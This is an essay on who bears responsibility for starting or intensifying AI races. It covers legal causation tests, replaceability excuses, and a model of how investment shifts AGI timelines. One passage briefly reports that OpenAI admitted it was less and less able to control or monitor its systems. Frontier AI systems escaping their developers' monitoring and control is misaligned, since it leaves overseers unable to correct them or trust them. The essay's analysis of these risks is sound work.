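# Responsibility for Starting or Intensifying AI Races

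## What an AI race is and which acts are blamed for it

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states speed up their work on artificial intelligence because they fear that others will reach a goal first. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The main competitors are a few frontier labs (the organisations that train the most capable models of their time) and, behind them, the governments of the United States and China.

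Many people, including founders of the leading labs, believe that particular past acts started this competition or made it worse. They name the founding of the London company DeepMind and its sale to Google, the founding of OpenAI, the launch of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They also name talk of an arms race with China and the work of the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders and writers who took up AI because they feared it could cause a catastrophe. Whether the blame is deserved depends on the historical question of what happened and the ethical question of what someone must have done to deserve it.

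### How a race differs from ordinary rivalry

Car makers release new models every year to win buyers, and a maker that comes second one year can do well the next. This kind of rivalry is often beneficial. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites the inverted U that economists describe, in which more competition spurs innovation up to a point and discourages it beyond that.

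Participants in an AI race build and deploy AI quickly because they feel they must do so to keep their position or even survive, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) had already called the fear of being inferior an essential motive for AI research in China, the United States and Europe. The fear need not be selfish. According to AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), OpenAI's backers worried that AI would end up under the control of Google, which they did not trust with it.

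A rough test of a developer's motive is to ask what it would do if its rivals verifiably slowed down. A firm that is after sales would take their customers, while one that hurries out of fear would no longer have a reason to hurry. Most AI companies probably have both motives, so the answer is a matter of degree, and outsiders have to judge it from what people say and do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a stricter definition. They say an actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI stem mainly from the goal of getting there faster than others. Such an actor avoids any rule or promise that would slow it down, and tries to slow its competitors. They add that a race needs a finish line, which gross domestic product, for example, does not have. The only finish line they find plausible for AGI is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough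 to let its holder dominate the world. By that standard, they doubted in 2025 that anyone was yet racing to AGI, although the rhetoric had moved that way. The broader definition needs no such finish line, so someone who says that OpenAI started the AI race has to show only that developers now hurry because they fear each other, not that any of them seeks world domination.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain why a race is hard to leave, using the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of how two parties can each choose sensibly and both end up worse off. Two developers each decide whether to race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, 2 instead of 0 if it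 races), so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

The two authors attribute this picture to advocates of racing and reject it. They argue that racing brings dangers that would also reach the winner, and that the rival's choice is not fixed, since an opponent is more likely to race against someone who is already racing. The second point matters for blame, because a developer that points to a rival's haste may have helped to cause it.

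Some experimental evidence suggests that a contest changes behaviour in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option paid more immediately and moved a player ahead faster, but it made that player more likely to suffer a setback after winning or tying. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the worry with AI is that everybody else would be harmed too. The experiment does not show whether people would be more or less careful in that case.

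The contestants in an AI race can be companies or states, and it is not always easy to tell which. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on games that simulate the development of advanced AI. Sometimes companies raced only each other, especially where governments left them alone and ignored the risks. In most games, states raced each other through companies. A single act by a company can therefore contribute to both a commercial race and a national one.

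### The main events

The acts that people blame for the race fall within about fifteen years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
| December 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announce OpenAI, at first a non-profit laboratory |
| May 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters |
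| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff, among them Dario and Daniela Amodei, found Anthropic |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public |
| February 2023 | Meta offers its LLaMA language models to researchers; the weights leak online soon afterwards |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra; the heads of several rival labs call for a slowdown |

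### The race in late 2026

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Moments earlier, the company had admitted that it was less and less able to control or even monitor its systems, according to the Reuters report *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026). The report attributes the pace of releases partly to money, since OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to go public within months at valuations that could exceed a trillion dollars.

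More people inside the labs described their own employers as racing in 2026 than in earlier years. In July, about 1,200 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, writing of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", the point at which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

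Most employees at the labs did not sign the letter, and their views are unknown. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a count in which just under 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The count used headcounts from LinkedIn. But the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who are better placed than most to know why their companies hurry.

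The language became harsher in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic on the 8th and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but said Anthropic was trying its best.

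*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a clear account of the motive for racing. Pachocki recalls that from about 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned for, because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and to influence what AGI would do to the world. He gives the same reason for OpenAI's present work on AI that improves itself. Yet he also says he does not think a great acceleration is right for the research community as a whole, which puts him in a position close to the prisoner's dilemma.

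On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow the rate at which its models improve. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), warns of a "race to the bottom" that commercial incentives encourage, and says that Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft made similar calls.

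Some people doubted this. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that there is a race but sees it as a race for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was winning it. If Karpf is right, much of what the labs call fear is commercial ambition, and pointing to a dangerous rival is a weaker defence. The insiders' testimony is evidence against a purely commercial motive, though insiders have an interest in how others see them.

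The Trump administration rejected a pause because it believed its rival would not stop, which is the reasoning that defines a race. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "because the Chinese won't pause." However, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they describe a race narrative that has taken hold in the United States. A country that mistakenly fears its rival is racing will still speed up, and may eventually frighten the rival into racing too.

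Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that by late November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to release. Some were asking whether to train new ones at all.

So the question of who brought this about matters today as well as to historians. Altman, Musk and Amodei, who now want the race to slow, all appear in the table above as founders. People who think these men created the danger will hesitate to let them set the terms for ending it, and may want their companies to bear more of the burden. Some people also feel that an earlier resolution was broken. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with many readers in the AI safety community, one writer recalled an AI race as the very thing that everyone in the early 2010s had hoped to avoid.

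### The vocabulary of responsibility

Panic buying is a race of a humbler sort. A nurse fills up her car before a night shift. A neighbour sees her at the pump, remembers a rumour about shortages and pulls in behind; others see the two of them, and by evening the station is dry. The nurse has causal responsibility for the shortage, because her stop contributed to it. She has no moral responsibility, which would make her a fit target of blame, because there was nothing wrong with buying petrol that she needed. In talk about AI it is easy to slide from the one to the other. "OpenAI started the race" can be a statement about causes or an accusation, and a speaker may prove the first and treat the second as proved along with it. (What counts as starting something, and whether it matters that someone else would have done the same, are harder questions than the nurse's case suggests.)

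Blame for an act is also different from blame for its outcome. Someone who makes up a warning that the town's gas station will close at noon, and posts it online, has done something wrong even if nobody reads it. If half the town reads it and buys all the gas, people can blame him for the shortage too. Similarly, if a lab releases a model carelessly, showing that the release made no difference to the race answers only the charge about the outcome, and the lab may still deserve blame for the carelessness.

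Someone accused of doing wrong can offer a justification or an excuse. An ambulance driver who takes the last forty litres of fuel has a justification, because taking it was right in the circumstances, and the drivers behind ought to accept that. Someone who fills a garage with cans of fuel because the council wrongly announced a month's closure has an excuse. The hoarding left others short for no good reason, but the mistake was reasonable, so the hoarder is less to blame, or not to blame at all.

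AI developers offer both justifications and excuses, often together. Amodei offers a justification when he writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. That justification depends on whether Anthropic's presence does make things better. Citing "intense competitive pressure" sounds more like an excuse, because it concedes that a slower pace might be wiser and explains why no company adopts one alone. The excuse is weaker if the company making it helped create the pressure. Developers also cannot easily say that they had no control over events, since Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insists that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it.

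For each disputed act, we can ask whether it contributed to the race, whether a reasonable person at the time could have foreseen that it would, what the people who did it intended, and what else they could have done. The answers can support different judgments about blame. The nurse contributed to the shortage but could hardly have foreseen it, while the man who gave the false warning could easily have foreseen its effect, even if he meant it only as a joke. Accusers perhaps most often skip the last question, because it requires them to name an alternative that was available at the time and say how it would have turned out. A founder who could only join a race or watch it is in a different position from one who could have built the same company more quietly, or waited.

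## Starting, hastening and intensifying a race

Someone who says that an act "started the AI race" may mean that there would have been no race without it. Often the speaker means something weaker, such as that the act hastened the race or the arrival of AGI. The speaker may also mean that the act intensified the race, making it worse by adding entrants, money or haste, or by making restraint harder. These are separate charges, and proving one does not prove the others.

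Hastening AGI and intensifying a race often go together, but either can happen without the other. A lab with no rivals could make a discovery that brings AGI forward by five years, but there would be no race to intensify. A politician whose speech wrecks talks on sharing safety research intensifies a race by making restraint harder, even if the speech doesn't change when AGI arrives.

Intensifying a race is a safety concern in its own right. According to Rendall and colleagues, a race for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably leave less time to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. It would also draw time and money away from safety research, and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research. Rendall and colleagues also fear that officials might accept a double-digit percentage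 risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Showing that some race was unavoidable does not answer these concerns, because intensifying it could still make it more dangerous.

### The but-for test

Courts in the English-speaking world usually say that an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this but-for test is appealing because we care whether what someone did made a difference.

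The answer can be hard to establish. Suppose someone destroys the life preserver on a tug, and later a crewman falls overboard and drowns. To know whether destroying it made a difference, we would have to know whether anybody would have thought of the life preserver and thrown it far enough in time. It can also be unclear what to imagine in place of the act. If OpenAI had never been founded, Altman and Musk might have started a similar lab a year later, given their money and talent to an existing one, or lost interest in AI. The verdict on OpenAI depends on which alternative we imagine, and people who disagree about the verdict have often just imagined different ones.

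The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. England would not have defeated the Spanish Armada without timber in Scotland or oxygen in the air, yet no historian lists these among the causes. Modern AI would have developed differently without the graphics chips that engineers designed for video games, but nobody holds gamers responsible for starting an AI race.

The cases in which the but-for test excludes real causes matter more here. In a 1902 Massachusetts case, two noisy motorcycles startled a horse, injuring its owner and damaging his wagon. If either motorcycle alone would have made the horse bolt, then it would still have bolted had either rider been absent, so under the but-for test neither rider caused the accident. This is overdetermination, in which two causes are each sufficient for the same result. Similarly, if two companies had announced enormous AGI projects in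 the same week, and either announcement alone would have started their competitors racing, the test would count neither company as a cause of the race.

In pre-emption, by contrast, one event causes the harm before another can. For example, a fire burns down a house shortly before a second fire reaches it. The house would have burned that day anyway, so the first fire again fails the but-for test, but it clearly destroyed the house, and courts hold the person who set it liable. A lab that sets off a race when another lab is about to do the same is like the first fire. The other lab's readiness to start the race does not show that the first lab had no part in what happened.

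One fix is to describe the effect more precisely. Without the first fire, the house would not have burned at that hour and in that way. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a description precise enough to handle every awkward case seems to make everything a cause of everything else. "The race as we know it would not have happened without DeepMind" is true in this sense, but it is hardly an accusation, because the same could be said of so many other things.

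### Causes as parts of a sufficient set

The legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a better repair in 1959, and the American legal scholar Richard Wright developed it further. In Wright's version, from *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), a condition contributed to a result if it belonged to some set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it. This is usually called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set".

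For example, these conditions were together enough to burn down the house: a fire, oxygen, something to burn along the way, no downpour, and a house still standing when the fire arrived. The other conditions would not have been enough without the fire, so the fire was a cause. The arsonist's pink ribbon was not a cause, because the conditions were enough without it. If two fires merge and reach the house together, both are causes, because each belongs to a sufficient set of conditions that leaves out the other. A fire that arrives after the house has burned down belongs to no such set, so it is not a cause.

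The NESS test also applies when many parties cause a harm together. Wright discusses a 1904 New York case in which 26 mill owners each put a little sewage into a creek. No single discharge would have harmed the landowner downstream, but together they made his property useless. Suppose any twenty of them would have been enough. Then no single mill was necessary or sufficient, but each was a necessary member of some group of exactly twenty, so each contributed.

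This may be the best model for an AI race, which probably takes several well-funded labs, a supply of chips and investors who are afraid of missing out. If three strong labs are enough for a race and five exist, all five contributed to it, and none can deny this by pointing out that the other four would have raced anyway. The drawback is that the test is too easy to meet. A great many people count as contributing to the race, and the test doesn't show how much each contributed, let alone how to divide the blame.

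### "AGI was coming anyway"

In ordinary speech, changing the date of an event can be a way of causing it, which weakens the common defence that an act changed only the date. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed this out in *Event-causation* (1987) with the example of a forest. Heavy rain falls in April, and there are electrical storms in May and June. The forest is too wet to burn in May, but in June lightning sets it alight. This particular fire would not have happened without the April rain, but nobody would say that the rain caused it, since the rain only delayed the burning. Now suppose there was no rain, and lightning burned the forest in May when it would otherwise have burned in June. We would readily say that the May lightning caused the fire, even though it only made the forest burn sooner.

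Bennett concluded that to cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time rather than later or never. He admitted exceptions. A massage might both delay and cause a patient's death if it dislodges a blood clot that was about to kill him but also sets off something else that kills him two hours later.

Penelope Mackie replied in 1992. She agreed that we talk about hastening and delaying differently but doubted that this reveals what causes are. She explained the difference by how hastening and delaying each relate to preventing. The April rain, for example, prevented a fire in May, and it sounds odd to call the same rain both a preventer and a cause. Mackie leaned towards the view that whatever delays an event is one of its causes, and that saying so only sounds unnatural. She also noticed that we are reluctant to call some hasteners causes. If a signalman sends a train down the slightly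 shorter of two tracks, it arrives five minutes early, but it would be strange to say that he caused its arrival.

Neither Bennett's view nor Mackie's gives much support to the claim that "AGI was coming anyway" is a complete defence. On Bennett's view, an act that brings AGI forward is one of its causes, and Mackie's view adds that an act that delays AGI may be a cause too. The defence is especially hard to maintain for deaths. As Bennett observed, no one who is killed would otherwise have lived for ever, so every killer only hastens a death, but killers are not excused because their victims would have died eventually.

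The defence is right that some acts resemble the signalman's. An engineer whose improvement brings AGI forward by a week has perhaps not caused it in any sense that matters. But the signalman's case differs from the lightning's in certainty as well as in length of time. The train was almost as sure to arrive by the longer track, whereas a forest that survives May might get a wet June and never burn. Bringing an event forward often removes chances for it not to happen. If AGI arrives in 2028 instead of 2035, there are seven fewer years in which governments might agree on limits or researchers might make it safer. Anyone who says that AGI was coming anyway should therefore say when it was coming and how certain that was.

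A company could also cause AGI by delaying it, as the massage caused the patient's death. Suppose it buys a faster rival, shuts down the rival's project, and builds AGI itself five years later. It deserves credit for the delay, but it still built AGI.

A simpler weakness of "AGI was coming anyway" is that it is about the technology and not the race. Even if AGI was certain to arrive at some point, it might not have been certain to arrive through a contest between frightened rivals, so the remark does not address the charge that someone started one.

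### "Somebody else would have done it"

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, told The New York Times (2023) that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Hinton was worried about how bad actors could use AI, Fortune (2023) reported, but people give the same excuse for their part in the race. Altman had used a similar one in a 2015 email to Musk, before they founded OpenAI.

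Philosophers call this the replaceability argument. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. If I had not done it, somebody else would have.
2. They would have done it about as soon.
3. They would have done it no more carefully than I did.
4. So my doing it left the world no worse off.
5. Nobody deserves blame for an act that left the world no worse off.
6. So I do not deserve blame.

It is debatable whether somebody else would have done Hinton's work. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others were working on similar methods, but for decades there were few such people, and Hinton was harder to replace than most of those who now borrow his excuse. The blogger henryaj, relying on the journalist Karen Hao, raises a later case in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. When Amodei was still at OpenAI, he wanted to use all ten thousand processors of a new Microsoft supercomputer for one language model,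 and many of his colleagues doubted that it would work. The blogger suspects that nobody else was ready to spend so much on language models, but admits that we cannot know. If researchers at the lab best placed to try it needed persuading, it is at least doubtful that anyone elsewhere was ready to do it instead.

If many companies copy a success, that is poor evidence that one of them would have done the same thing had the first company not done it, because the imitators and their investors have seen it work. What they were doing and planning before the success is better evidence.

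Sometimes the rivals who would take a company's place are competing only because they expect others to compete. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses an imaginary company, OpenMind, that creates minds by simulating human brains and is tempted to mistreat them because it expects its competitors to get ahead otherwise. The paper calls this reasoning self-fulfilling. If every company acts on it, they create the competition they fear, and if every company ignores it, the reason for acting on it fades. The paper adds that OpenMind, as the front runner, has a special duty not to contribute to a dangerous race. Similarly, a company building AGI can hardly excuse itself by pointing to rivals who are in the field only because they expected that company to be there.

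Suppose, though, that there was a substitute. It still matters how soon they would have acted. If somebody else would have done the same thing three years later, the original act brought it forward by three years, and the excuse has turned into an admission of hastening. (Putting numbers on such gaps is difficult, though people have tried.)

The claim about care can work for or against the defence. If the substitute would have been more careful, the original act is worse. If the substitute would have been more reckless, the person who acted first may have done some good, and can offer a justification rather than an excuse. Many founders of AI labs say something like this. Their argument depends on displacing the reckless competitor, and it is not obvious that founding a lab displaces anyone. An engineer who takes a job at a lab displaces whoever would otherwise have taken it, but the number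 of labs is not fixed in this way. Even if somebody else would have started a lab in the founder's place, that person may still start one, and then there are two.

The remaining, moral premise is that nobody deserves blame for an act that left the world no worse off. People who judge acts purely by their consequences have reason to accept something like it, but it leads to the same problem as the motorcycle example. If ten companies are each willing to do something terrible, each can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it. Under this premise nobody is to blame, and each wrongdoer becomes safer from blame as their number grows. Courts reject this result when they hold the person who set the first fire liable even though another fire was approaching.

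Most people seem to think that being replaceable reduces a person's responsibility without removing it. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) asked people about an imaginary village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor build a ship together. Participants held the tailor more responsible for the ship when the village had few other tailors. Blame for a bad outcome might work differently from credit for a good one, but *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* reports something similar for a death to which two people had contributed, one after the other. Participants blamed the first person less the more likely they thought the death would have been without him.

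Such studies measure how people judge, not how they should, but they may also give us reason to distrust the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. Wu and Gerstenberg describe a 2013 experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which more people were willing to let a mouse die for a fixed sum of money when the decision was part of a market trade than when they decided alone. A trader can think that somebody else will make the deal. People who find this excuse so comforting will probably overestimate how often it is true.

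I think replaceability mainly affects how much harm a person is responsible for. If someone else would have done the same thing just as soon and just as carelessly, the act added little or no harm, and it would be unfair to blame the person for all the damage. They are still to blame for any recklessness. Hinton needs this excuse less than most, because basic research on neural networks was not reckless in itself, and he has a better defence if he could not have foreseen where it would lead.

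### Four ways to feed a race

An accuser also has to explain how the act contributed to the race. An act can do so by adding an entrant, provoking rivals, equipping rivals, or persuading people that they are in a race. A single act can do several of these. For example, a company that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download may both equip and provoke its rivals.

The most direct way to intensify a race is to add an entrant. A new lab hires researchers, buys chips and becomes one more competitor for the others to watch. Even if it does nothing aggressive, its presence makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

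Provoking, equipping and persuading all work through other people's choices, and lawyers have disagreed about whether this counts as causation. Hart and Honoré did not apply their test to cases in which someone merely gives another person a reason or an opportunity to act. Wright dropped these restrictions because he thought they confused who contributed to an outcome with who should answer for it. His view seems right for AI races because a race consists largely of people responding to one another.

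Ordinary people also consider influence when they judge responsibility. Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, in *Responsibility for influencing others*, had fifty people rate how responsible club members were for the result of a vote, on a scale from 0 to 10. Members who knew that others could see how they voted got 8.3 on average, those who didn't know they were seen got 7.9, and those who voted independently got 7.6. These differences are small, but in another experiment, mentors who advised others how to vote scored about a point higher than independent voters. In both experiments, each person had only one vote.

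A developer provokes its rivals when they speed up in response to its actions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players reacted both to falling behind and to their opponent's move in the previous round. So a lab that cuts corners may make its competitors more likely to cut corners too, even if it never overtakes them.

Equipping rivals means giving them something that makes them faster, such as a trained model, a method or simply the knowledge that a method works. henryaj gives the example of scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more computing power. After their discovery, a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model with much less fear of wasting the money.

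Finally, someone can contribute to a race by persuading people that they are already in one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if China, for example, does not plan to build AGI quickly, other countries have no urgent need to race. They add that losing would be much less frightening if AGI did not let the winner dominate everyone else. So anyone who convinces a government that its rival is rushing to build AGI, or that whoever comes second loses everything, gives it a reason to race, whether or not the claim is true.

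## Estimating how far a decision moved AI timelines

In early 2023 Oliver Habryka and Paul Christiano estimated how much earlier AGI would arrive because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. Christiano thought the launch had shortened AI timelines (estimates of when AGI will arrive) by 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka thought it had shortened them by 8 to 16 weeks. Both were guessing, but they gave numbers and reasons, which people who blame someone for the AI race seldom do. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum popular in the AI safety community. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI had used RLHF for ChatGPT, so Christiano was partly defending his own work.

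### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI research as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and by making OpenAI more valuable. Christiano found this unreasonable. He doubted that the launch had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation, and thought that much of the money it attracted would have come a little later anyway. He thought it was better to ask how much investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long.

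Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Habryka was comparing his $10 billion with total world investment in AI in 2023, which he estimated at $200 to $500 billion. About $100 billion of that would go to new companies, and the rest would be spent within firms such as Google and Microsoft. Ten billion is 2 to 5% of that total, and Christiano did not dispute a rise of that size. He estimated it would bring AGI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year. His figure of 1 to 4 weeks was a broader guess about what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT at all.

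Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about replaceability. Christiano thought that ChatGPT made such an impression because most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. Habryka was less sure that a substitute was coming, since no lab without ties to OpenAI had built a similar training process.

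Habryka also thought that a good part of the new money would go straight into building AGI, and so count for three to five times as much as the average AI dollar. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* gives this some support. It reports that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier work even now, so the average AI dollar cannot do much to advance the frontier. But ChatGPT needed a great many chips just to answer its users, and that spending buys no research.

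Finally, Habryka allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race drastically. An unlikely effect can account for much of the expected shift in timelines if it is large enough. For example, a 5% chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by two years adds about five weeks. Nobody can check such a probability, and someone could double it without any new evidence, which would add another five weeks.

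Underlying this was a more general disagreement about what drives investment in technology. Christiano believed that it depends largely on fundamentals, such as what the models could do, while Habryka gave more weight to single events. Christiano objected that if we credit ChatGPT with a huge effect, we will want to do the same for GPT-3, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI, Google's early caution and much else, and the combined effects will exceed the total to be explained. Habryka replied that investment might vary by half from year to year, and that perhaps half of that variation depended on products. By his estimate, products therefore accounted for $50 to $125 billion. An effect of $10 billion would be 8 to 20% of that, which did not seem like much for the most successful AI product so far.

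Christiano later conceded part of the statistical point. Independent effects partly cancel out, so a hundred factors that each push investment up or down by $10 billion typically shift it by only $100 billion, rather than the $1 trillion they would if they all pushed the same way. Many events can therefore each have had a sizeable effect.

### What investors actually did

Habryka's total for 2023 was about right, or somewhat high. The best figures measure two different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts takeovers, share offerings and other deals that put money into AI companies. *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart from the asset manager Vanguard, shows what the largest cloud companies spend on data centres and other capital projects. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, especially in the earlier years.

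| Year | Corporate investment in AI ($ billion) | Capital spending of the largest cloud companies ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 361 | 131 |
| 2022 | 253 | 159 |
| 2023 | 201 | 154 |
| 2024 | 253 | 241 |
| 2025 | 582 | 416 |
| 2026 | not yet known | 777 (full-year estimate) |

In 2023, $10 billion was 5% of the first measure and about 3% of the two together. The sums have since grown much larger. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, which is $10 billion every four or five days. If ChatGPT is responsible for even 5% of the cloud companies' spending in 2026, its effect this year is about $39 billion.

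It is unclear whether ChatGPT was responsible for that much. An analyst at the research firm SRG told CIO Dive, a trade publication, that growth had been particularly strong since the launch of ChatGPT, when "AI fever took hold". This is a common account, but the figures fit it only loosely. Neither measure rose in 2023, the first full year after the launch, and the boom began in 2024. Data centres take time to plan and build, so ChatGPT could still be a cause, but by 2024 investors had also seen GPT-4 and several rival models. GPT-4 came out only fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so yearly totals cannot separate their effects. Someone who believes in fundamentals can say that investors were responding to what the models could do, and that ChatGPT was just the first place they saw it.

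### A simple model

To turn a rise in investment into a number of weeks, suppose that AGI arrives when yearly investment in AI reaches some unknown level, and that investment multiplies by g every year. An act then raises investment permanently by a share x. Ordinary growth would have produced the same rise after s years, where g to the power s equals 1 + x. Solving for s tells us how much sooner AGI arrives:

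s = ln(1 + x) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If investment grows by a factor of 2.5 each year (g = 2.5), a permanent rise of 5% brings AGI forward by 0.0488 / 0.916 = 0.053 years, or about 19 days. A doubling brings it forward by about 9 months. The level of investment AGI requires cancels out of the formula, so we do not need to know that level or when AGI would otherwise have come.

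The model helps show where Habryka and Christiano disagree. A rise of 2 to 5% moves the date by 8 to 19 days, close to the one or two weeks Christiano estimated. If each extra dollar counts for three to five ordinary ones, as Habryka believed, the effective rise is 6 to 25% and the date moves by 3 to 13 weeks. That multiplier therefore explains most of the difference between their estimates, and the small chance Habryka gave to a drastic change could explain the rest.

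The answer also depends on which growth rate is used for g. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* estimates that the big cloud companies' capital spending is growing 70% a year. Computing power grows faster than spending because chips also improve. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Another Epoch AI estimate is that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If progress toward AGI depends on computing power, one of these two higher rates is the better choice, since 5% more money still buys roughly 5% more computing power.

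| What grows | g | Shift from a 5% rise | Shift from a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' capital spending | 1.7 | 34 days | 16 months |
| The example above | 2.5 | 19 days | 9 months |
| Capacity of all AI chips | 3.3 | 15 days | 7 months |
| Computing power for training frontier models | 5 | 11 days | 5 months |

An act moves the date of AGI less when the field is growing faster, because ordinary growth soon supplies whatever the act added. It moves the date more when growth is slow, so the growth rate that matters is the one around the time AGI arrives. Vanguard's chart shows spending levelling off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If the growth of all the relevant inputs fell to 30% a year, a lasting 5% rise in them would bring AGI forward by 68 days, and a doubling would bring it forward by more than two and a half years.

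Slower growth in computing power could delay advanced AI by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. It argues that this length has grown in proportion to computing power, partly because companies that buy more of it also discover better methods. Using OpenAI's projection that growth in its computing power will slow, the paper estimates that AI able to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the past trend continued. The model excludes the possibility that AI improves itself through better software alone, which would make extra chips less important.

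### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that the rise is permanent. Suppose instead that AGI requires a certain total amount of spending, and that an act adds 5% for one year only. The extra money equals 18 days of spending at that year's rate. If developers reach the required total four years later, when spending is 39 times as high, they would spend the same sum in about half a day, so the act would bring AGI forward by only that long. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether ChatGPT raised investment temporarily or permanently.

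An act might also change the growth rate itself, for example by convincing companies that they must outspend each other every year. If AGI was five years away at g = 2.5, raising g to 2.6 brings it forward by about two and a half months, four times the effect of a permanent 5% rise. Such a small change in g would be hard to detect in the yearly figures. Habryka's worry about a changed race makes most sense as a worry about the growth rate.

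The simple formula also omits diminishing returns, but this matters less than one might expect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the path from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Total computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling the amount devoted to research only doubles the pace of research. Better models also speed up research, so the first half of the path takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. In this model, a permanent 5% rise in research computing at the outset would bring the end of the path forward by about 8 days. The simple formula gives 13 days at the same rate of growth. Diminishing returns weaken both the extra 5% and ordinary growth, so ordinary growth still takes about as long to provide the same gain. The formula gives a somewhat larger shift because it ignores the time that extra computing power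 needs to produce results.

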